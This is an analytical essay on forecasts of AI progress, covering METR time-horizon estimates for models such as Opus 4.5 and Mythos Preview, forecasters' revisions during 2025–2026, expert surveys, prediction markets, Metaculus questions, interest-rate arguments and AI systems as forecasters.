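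- **Succeed at 80% of month-long tasks.** He gave this a 25% chance by the start of 2028, because time horizons would have to double every 96 days.
- **Automate research engineering.** He expected this to take more than another year, with a median of around two.
- **Automate the rest of AI research.** He allowed roughly 3 to 18 months more.

AI would therefore have to be early at the first step and unusually quick at the other two. Greenblatt's forecast for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because steady progress in 2025 made him think a fairly fast trend was more likely to last for years, which partly offset the missing jump. Kokotajlo disagreed with him mainly about whether each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. Kokotajlo saw a 35% chance that this effect would make horizons grow at least twice as fast as Greenblatt projected on the way to month-long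 tasks, while Greenblatt put the chance at 10% to 15%.

Greenblatt's revision from 25% to 15% was moderate, and it was based on eight months of results rather than on GPT-5 alone. One reader asked whether he was reading too much into that model, since OpenAI might have designed it to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That is a good reason not to treat GPT-5 as the best OpenAI could do. The revision roughly halves the odds, which by Bayes' rule is the right change if the eight months of results were about half as likely if AI automates its own research by 2029 as if it doesn't.

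### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and METR measured its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. If horizons had doubled every 170 days, they would have reached that length in early February 2026.

The estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, 289 minutes, was very uncertain, with an upper bound more than four times as high. In the online argument that followed, one critic said people were updating far too much on it. The critic compared Opus 4.5's scores on other benchmarks with the usual trend, found the model about a month ahead, and concluded that its horizon should be 190 to 210 minutes.

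Other commenters noted that only 14 of the tasks took a person between one and four hours, so a company could raise its horizon by training on a few similar problems. Someone replied by pointing out that most of Opus 4.5's improvement was on longer tasks. It solved about half of the tasks that take 4 to 16 hours, but only a quarter of those that take 2 to 4 hours and none of those that take 16 to 32, a pattern that METR's smooth curve fits poorly.

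In January 2026, METR used a larger set of tasks to estimate Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. Applying the largest correction METR made in March would lower that to 256, still above the critic's range. The estimate's interval of 170 to 729 minutes includes the critic's figures, so they could be right. But a forecaster who dismissed Opus 4.5 as an outlier and waited for slower growth to resume would have been surprised again by the next model. One sceptic in the discussion had bet Kokotajlo that horizons would level off before 8 hours, and expected to lose.

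### Predicting METR's result for Opus 4.6

While METR is still testing a new model, forecasters try to predict the result from the scores that companies publish on release day. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex almost immediately afterwards. One forecaster made a prediction for both by extending the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

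1. Estimate a single ability score for each model from ten benchmarks.
2. Take the eight recent models that METR had already measured, and fit a line relating their ability scores to the logarithm of their time horizons.
3. Use that line to convert each new model's ability score into hours.

The line closely fitted the known horizons of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. The new models' horizons were harder to estimate because each model had only three or four usable scores, and the companies had chosen which scores to publish. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was far higher than the forecaster's social media followers had guessed, mainly because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2.

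Two weeks later, Google published a long list of scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the forecaster added them to the fit, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and GPT-5.3-Codex moved ahead of Opus 4.6, although there was no new information about either model. A converted estimate can therefore change substantially just because a third company has released a model.

The followers' average guess for Opus 4.6 was 7.9 hours. The forecaster guessed about 8.7, suspecting that Anthropic had published its most flattering scores. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, so the guesses were too low by 0.5 to 0.6 doublings, or about two months of progress. But METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the estimate is little help in judging who was right. Greenblatt's projection also fell within that interval. A doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the newer tasks would have reached 7.5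 hours by then.

### Greenblatt and very large software projects

Greenblatt revised his forecast in early 2026 partly because models were unexpectedly strong and partly because of his own tests. He had built a harness and used it to give models two software projects that he thought would take one person 3 to 30 years.

He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then mostly left the models to work, occasionally reminding them of priorities. The models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each project. One result matched or beat a large closed-source program in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. Code quality was low in both projects.

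Greenblatt's second Redwood Research post explains why models did so well. When a task is easy to check, a model can write its own tests, fix whatever fails and repeat this for as long as someone pays for the computing. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. Easy checking therefore helps during the work as well as in training.

He estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas, around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of 4 and called this a key place where he had been wrong. He thought the horizon at 90% success was much shorter.

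The same harness did less well on an AI research problem that people had already worked on heavily. The models made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. When he tried to automate safety research, the biggest obstacle was bad judgment. He thought agents' judgment was improving much more slowly than their general abilities.

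That explains why such a large surprise about software moved his main forecast by only 11 points. Little AI research is both easy to check and possible without new ideas. Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment meets both conditions, but choosing a large experiment and interpreting the results usually doesn't. He expected AI companies that automated only the first kind of work to hit other limits quickly. His forecast also rose because he expected much larger training runs in 2026 and thought better harnesses would get more out of existing models.

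Greenblatt raised his probability from 15% to about 26% that, by the end of 2028, AI would be so capable that a company could fire everyone working on AI research and slow that research by only about 5%. He gave a 30% chance by the same date to a different milestone, "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would do better to fire those people than to go back to the AI of 2020. Comparing that 30% with the earlier 15% would overstate the change. He warned that the 26% estimate was unstable. In the week before publishing, he had moved toward later dates just by thinking about the question more.

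The gap between his medians also overstates the typical wait he expected between milestones. His median for parity was early 2031, and his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was about three and a half years later. But if parity arrived before 2035, he expected TED-AI only about 1.75 years after it. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, pushing the later median back by more than the typical wait. He also thought that if parity came early, the next step would probably be quick.

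He expected AI to reach 50% time horizons of years to decades on easily checked software tasks by the end of 2026. The Bun port in May fits that forecast, but nobody has measured horizons that long on a fixed set of tasks.

### The 87 hours inferred for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It scored about 8 points higher on the company's version of the ECI than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post written before METR published a result for Mythos, converted that gain into a time horizon.

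The calculation started with Anthropic's estimate that its models had improved 4.28 times as fast since Opus 4.6 as before. Two months at that pace equal about 8.6 months at the old one. If horizons used to double every three months, that is 2.86 doublings. Starting from 12 hours,

12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours.

The 4.28 figure depends on a single new model. Anthropic also estimated the change in speed since Opus 4.5 and got 1.86. The author read the 8-point jump off a chart. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, 8 points take about six months, which is two doublings and gives a horizon of about 49 hours, whereas Todd got about 40 hours from the same index.

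METR's published 50% horizon, at least 16 hours, is compatible with all of these estimates. Its 80% horizon, 4 hours, is a better test. A 50% horizon of 87 hours would be 22 times as long as that. The ratio was only 11 to 14 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so 87 hours is probably too high.

The blogger also considered what would happen if time horizons now doubled every month. By the end of 2026, models would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The blogger didn't expect this and thought Mythos was probably an outlier. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. The blogger still gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all AI research before 2028 if regulation and other constraints mostly didn't interfere.

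Todd was more cautious about the same jump. He considered four explanations:

- Mythos was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up on tests where it had been behind.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount and couldn't keep doing so.
- Models had begun to learn general skills that make each further doubling easier.
- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

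He favoured the first two. He thought the fourth didn't fit, because Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6x gain in researchers' productivity implied that overall progress would be only about 1.2x faster. Todd expected something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) in three to four years if the existing trend continued, and in one to two years if it sped up.

He also listed in advance the results that would help him decide, including Mythos's 80% horizon and the ECI scores of the next one or two big releases. METR estimated Mythos's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which was shorter than he had predicted. By his figures, that was still two doublings from Opus 4.6's one hour in about two months.

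### Mathematics, GPT-6 Astra and METR's report

GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result in September 2026 came earlier than Alberto's informal trend had implied. But two people who announced big revisions to their forecasts that autumn gave more weight to AI's work in mathematics than to that result.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have said earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. He changed his mind over three months, after watching models go from winning school competitions in 2025 to solving hundreds of important open problems. About a month before his essay, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within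 a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He said he had made two large updates in the previous two months, one from AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research and the other from METR's report on Anthropic. He didn't give an earlier probability, so the size of his revision is unknown, but he said AI had been moving much faster than he anticipated even a year earlier.

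His number also rests on judgment alone. In the first of three public lectures that month, Christiano (2026) said that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events could supply a probability of AI takeover (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Most other forecasts in this debate also rest only on judgment, but few forecasters say so as plainly.

METR's report influenced other forecasters more directly. Lifland and colleagues named it as the biggest single reason they moved their forecast for Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Todd, who in the spring had thought it too early to say that progress was accelerating, now considered nearly full automation of Anthropic's research plausible by the end of 2027. That is within the one to two years he had given for the fast case,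 but he was extrapolating one company's ratings rather than giving his own median forecast.

Zvi Mowshowitz had already made major revisions and now made only minor changes, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He wrote on thezvi that he was surprised that others, including METR itself, were surprised. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress had sped up at least 1.5 times.

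How much a forecaster should have updated on the report depends on how much they already believed Anthropic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would confirm the company's account 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Confirmation would then triple the odds that the account is true. Someone who had given it a 40% chance should move to 67%, and someone who had given it 90% should move to 96%, so both a large and a small update can be correct. Mowshowitz really disagrees with the earlier doubt, but there were reasonable grounds for it, because Anthropic was reporting on itself and its staff's estimates of their own productivity were hard to trust.

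The November revisions also aren't independent. Most of these people reacted to the same redacted report, and they rely on one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and Todd had used Greenblatt's productivity estimate in the spring. Similar forecasts from this group are therefore weaker evidence than similar forecasts from as many people who had never read each other's work.

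### Forecasters who kept later dates

The researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo in an exchange published on 27 November. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that runaway AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he expects quick progress in the near term. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The two men agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that either probability calls for a serious plan.

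*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives a different reason for leaving a forecast unchanged. Narayanan accepts that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, but argues that jobs depend on much besides capability, so no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A forecaster can agree and still expect Automated Coder in 2027, because that milestone concerns one company's choice about its own engineers. Narayanan also makes an exception for a break such as AI that improves itself. METR's report, which came four months after his talk, is relevant to that exception.

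Gary Marcus has kept pointing to the models' unreliability, as he did when METR measured Mythos, and in September he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text don't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. Better coding scores give him little reason to change his view, since writing software requires much less of that understanding than most physical work does.

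Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, changed his view of coding agents without forecasting that AGI would come soon. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he put AGI about a decade away, partly because models couldn't keep learning from their work. A few months later, he was doing most of his programming through agents and wrote that they had basically started to work in December. The two statements are compatible because agents can be good enough for a programmer to use all day and still lack abilities that a general replacement for people would need.

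### Faster progress or a lower requirement

Most of the revisions came from new views about speed, but Kokotajlo and Patel also changed their minds about what a milestone requires.

| Forecaster | Revision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 25% to 15% for full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | slower progress than he had thought possible |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | required 80% horizon for Automated Coder cut from three years to one | the requirement |
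| Greenblatt, March 2026 | 15% to about 26%, same milestone and date | faster progress, and more to gain from better harnesses |
| Christiano, November 2026 | one in three for superintelligence within a year; no earlier figure | faster progress |
| Patel, November 2026 | from most of a decade to superintelligence by 2030 | mostly the requirement |

A revision about how fast AI is improving can be tested soon, because it implies a score or time horizon for the next model. Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time, for example, could be compared with new results within months. A revision about what AI needs to reach a milestone may go untested until AI reaches it or clearly fails to.

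New evidence can also raise the time horizon that a forecaster thinks automated research requires. Greenblatt found that models could handle months of easily checked software work without coming close to replacing researchers. A forecaster who had treated month-long tasks as the threshold for automated research, without specifying which tasks, should now set a higher threshold. The 20-fold gap between the two kinds of task is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months if horizons double every four months.

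Patel's revision is the clearest case of a forecaster lowering what he thinks a milestone requires. For a year and a half, he had argued that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that view and rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs, but he no longer thinks AI research needs those abilities.

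Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models have solved famous problems by being extremely persistent and combining ideas from many fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence they can ask powerful questions or open up new areas. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that make models better and don't need a theory of why they work. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI researcher he knows argues that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If much of AI research consists of finding such combinations, persistent models could do a great deal of it even with poor research taste.

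Greenblatt's March post points to the weakest part of this comparison, which is how hard it is to check an answer. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so a model can make thousands of failed attempts. Finding out whether an idea improves a frontier model may take an expensive training run, and no company can afford thousands of those. AI research is close enough to mathematics for Patel's argument to work if small, cheap experiments predict the results of large ones well. Otherwise, AI has to choose a few expensive experiments wisely. In March, Greenblatt thought models were at least several years from matching top experts at making those choices, given how fast they were improving at the time.

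## Expert surveys, superforecasters and prediction markets

Many of the people who moved their forecasts earlier in November 2026 had read the same METR report and one another's posts. Surveys and prediction markets include people outside that group, and most of their dates are later. In spring 2026, the median expert on one large panel expected AGI in 2050. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, the median was 2042 or 2098, depending on the question. These dates are for much more demanding milestones than Automated Coder, and some of the answers are almost two years old.

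### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of monthly surveys that began in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Its experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and the institute reports each group's answers separately.

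The panel stays largely the same, so a change in the results usually means that panelists changed their minds, not that different people answered. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given that METR's longest measured time horizon rose from under four hours to about twelve over the same nine months.

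For most questions, the institute reports each group's median answer, which hides how much the members disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and about half from differences between people. If the two variances are equal, a forecast that pools everyone's probabilities has twice the variance of a typical expert's, so it should be about 41% wider (√2 times as wide).

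The wording of the institute's questions has also caused confusion. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, then corrected its report after readers objected. The expected share of the panel choosing a scenario can differ greatly from the scenario's probability. If everyone is certain that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid", the average answer is 20%, but nobody thinks there is a 20% chance that most of the panel will choose it.

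### Eight-hour tasks by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of the eighth wave of its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours.

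Experts' median forecasts for time horizons were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2030. These forecasts imply 1.23 doublings in three to four years.

| Group | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 85 to 93 months |

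All three groups expected time horizons to double about every seven or eight months for the rest of 2026, close to METR's long-run figure. If horizons kept growing at the rate the experts expected for 2026, they would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' forecast of 2030 for that milestone therefore implies that growth will slow almost immediately to a quarter of that rate or less. Some experts may expect training to run into limits, and some may have allowed for METR no longer publishing time horizons. They may also not have checked their two forecasts against each other.

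On 8 May, soon after the short-range forecasts were made, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR puts the model's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, while Naam puts it at 4 hours. Depending on which figure is used, Mythos had either nearly reached or already passed the experts' median forecast for December, with more than seven months of the year left.

### What the panel means by AGI

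The AGI question in the eighth wave defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same announcement instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, so it isn't entirely clear which standard readers should have in mind.

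Panelists forecast whether the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than whether it would exist. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100, then the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

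The 2050 median assumes that the panel will agree this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. Including that chance lowers the probability of agreement by 2050 from 50% to 40% (0.8 × 50%). The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so the unconditional median is about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people. If forecasters disagree as much on this question as on LEAP questions in general, the pooled range from the 25th to the 75th percentile would also be about 37 years wide instead of 26.

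The ninth wave, in May and June, asked about risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. This matters for forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, although a company might still be able to use a model for research if it was banned from releasing it. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute didn't count this as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released them.

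### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before METR released its first time horizons in March 2025 and well before the coding agents of 2026.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its survey, all belonging to people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

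The survey mainly asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. The description of a Manifold market, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, lists the full-automation dates for the first three rounds.

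| Answers collected | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in every survey round, with the largest shift between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The predicted wait for HLMI has fallen from 45 years to 18.

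The second column is hard to reconcile with the first. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job. Full automation therefore can't come later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, though the definitions and the way they ask the questions probably explain some of it. "Occupation" may make respondents picture a surgeon or a teacher whose patients or pupils want a human being, while "task" suggests something self-contained. Respondents are told to consider what is feasible rather than what society will adopt, but they may not separate the two.

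Researchers expect AI to do narrower tasks much sooner. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which the combined answers of 2,778 researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of two coding-agent jobs by 2028: building a payment processing site from scratch, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI Impacts has also asked when AI could beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability on unfamiliar games, and GPT-6 Astra matched first-time players there in September 2026 when it could use its own memory features. The date for HLMI depends on the slowest task, which might be caring for a toddler or repairing a roof, so a survey date of 2042 for "every task" is compatible with very early dates for coding and games.

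### How wording and arithmetic move the date

Researchers can ask forecasters for the year by which the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% or 90%, or for the chance that it happens within a given number of years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years versions. The same person may answer them inconsistently, for example by naming 2040 as the 50% year but giving only a 30% chance by 2044. The fixed-years version has tended to produce later dates, so AI Impacts gives some respondents one version and some the other.

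Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. To produce the published median, an analyst must choose how to fit a smooth curve through each respondent's three points, and then how to combine the curves into one.

Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 20%. The average is 47%, so a curve that averages the probabilities for each year has almost reached 50%, which marks its median date. The middle answer is 30%, so a curve that takes the median probability for each year is still well below 50%. Neither method is wrong, but averaging gives more weight to the confident respondent, while taking the median ignores how confident she is.

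Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent those optimistic about their field. The effect is probably stronger at events about AI risk. In February 2026, the median forecast for AGI among 59 people at a summit on existential security was 2033.

A small poll in October 2026 shows how much a looser definition of AGI can change the forecasts. Cybernews, a news site, asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years, which put the median answer at three to five years. Yet 52.4% also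 thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, each of these percentages could easily be off by eight to ten points.

### From a price to a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. If a contract costs 40 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance, she expects to gain 20 cents by buying. Her purchases push the price up, and people who think the event is less likely push the price down by selling. The price at which buying and selling balance serves as the market's estimate of the event's probability.

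A prediction market's price can be a poor estimate of the probability of an event several years away, even if every trader is well informed. Suppose a contract on some AI milestone pays out in four years, everyone agrees the milestone won't happen by then, and a savings account pays 4% a year. A trader who bets against the milestone for 95 cents gets $1 back after four years, a return of only 1.3% a year. She would earn more from the savings account unless the bet cost less than 1 / 1.04⁴, or about 85 cents. The contract could therefore stay at almost 15 cents, although nobody expects the milestone to happen by then. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up.

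Thin trading is a more common problem with AI milestones. Manifold, where people trade with play money called mana (Ṁ), had a market on the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure for any model released by the end of August 2026. In September 2025, these were the prices in *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*:

| Horizon | Price |
|---|---|
| under 6 hours | 18% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 12% |
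| 8 to 12 hours | 22% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 17% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 19% |
| 24 hours or more | 11% |

The median is just under 12 hours, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 5.3 months, according to the market's description. But the page showed only Ṁ2,380, so a single trader could have moved any of these prices. The market on the AI Impacts survey showed only Ṁ54. It gave a 69% chance that the next round's forecast for full automation would be later than 2080, as it was in the round published in September.

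The time-horizon market is also hard to resolve under its own criteria, because METR's figure for Mythos, at least 16 hours, rules out the four lower ranges but doesn't settle which of the top two is right. A comment on a later copy of the market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, describes an informal poll that avoided this problem by using thresholds. About a dozen METR employees gave an average chance of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours.

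Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, which gives traders a stronger reason to correct a bad price. Both have listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by some date that it has achieved AGI. The price of such a contract is a poor measure of what AI can do, because the outcome depends on what the company chooses to announce. Prices on ordinary questions can be wrong too. One developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A gain that large requires many mispriced contracts as well as luck.

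### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has no trading. Forecasters enter their probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a median that gives more weight to recent entries. It rewards accuracy with points, and with prizes in some tournaments. Its scores are based on a logarithmic rule: a forecaster who gave probability p gets ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. If she really believes the chance is q, her expected score is

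q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p = q. For example, someone who believes 30% expects −0.61 if she enters 30%, −0.69 if she enters 50% and −0.76 if she enters 10%. She therefore has no reason to shade her answer, and there is no money to tie up. The drawback is that nobody profits by correcting a stale median, and on a question that may stay open for years, the points are a distant reward.

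One of the site's most quoted AI questions asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. A single system has to meet four criteria:

1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where common sense determines what a pronoun refers to.
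3. It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be one integrated system that can, for instance, explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game.

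*Montezuma's Revenge* was long a notoriously hard game for AI. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before earning any points, so a program that learns by trying random moves almost never gets its first reward. Current models are much better placed, since they have presumably read a walkthrough of the game, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, has finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images.

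In August 2025, the Metaculus median for this question was April 2027. By 26 July 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters, it had moved 16 months later, to August 2028, even though models had improved faster over the year than most people expected.

The passage of time alone could account for 11 of the 16 months of the shift. Suppose forecasters think the milestone has the same chance of arriving each month, provided it hasn't arrived already. The median date is then always the same distance away. It was 20 months away in August 2025, so eleven months later, without any bad news, it should still have been 20 months away, in March 2028.

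The criteria may account for the rest. The Loebner Prize has stopped running, so someone would have to organise an equivalent test, and someone also has to run the Atari test and publish the result. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, and a company has no commercial reason to train a frontier model without them. As models improve, the forecast depends less on their abilities and more on whether anyone will arrange to meet these conditions, or whether Metaculus will interpret them generously. A forecaster who realised this would move to a later date even while becoming more impressed with AI. The mix of forecasters may also have changed, and the median alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

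A second Metaculus question, on the first "general AI system", had a median forecast of October 2032 in July 2026. In 2020 the median was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). This question requires a harder Turing test and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from instructions, so it is a poor guide to when AI will write all of a company's software.

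### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect?

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that financial markets already contain a forecast of transformative AI. If people expect AI to make them much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If they expect it to kill them, they also have less reason to save. Either way, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives. Long-term rates were low by that standard, so investors apparently didn't expect it soon.

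A standard formula for the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure that growth would jump to 10% in five years, the short-term rate would then be 11%, and a ten-year bond bought today would yield about 7%. No reasonable person could miss a change that large.

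But suppose investors think there is only a 20% chance of the jump. A bond that pays $1 in ten years is then worth 0.8 × e^(−0.3) + 0.2 × e^(−0.7), or 69 cents, for a yield of 3.7%. That is 0.7 percentage points above the 3% yield without the jump, a difference that government borrowing, central banks and ordinary economic news could easily hide. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth within a few years, but very weak evidence about whether they give it a 20% chance.

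Interest rates are even weaker evidence about coding milestones. A company could reach Automated Coder without national growth changing much for years. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may also save more, which lowers rates. Borrowing to build data centres raises rates, regardless of what people believe about AGI. A trader who is right about AI when no one else agrees makes money only once others come to share her view.

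### AI systems as forecasters

On ordinary questions about politics, business and world events, AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts.

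Metaculus compares human and AI forecasters more directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that models weren't close to good human forecasters but now thinks they are.

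Astral Codex Ten doubts that this forecasting skill extends to AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem during the year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which may work badly in a field where the past few years have no close precedent. Some experts think the low forecasts need no special explanation, because AI abilities tend to rise together and a string of forecasts that were all too low may amount to one mistake rather than many. That is a reasonable defence of the forecasters' method, but it also means that their good record on elections and court cases is little assurance that they won't repeat the mistake.

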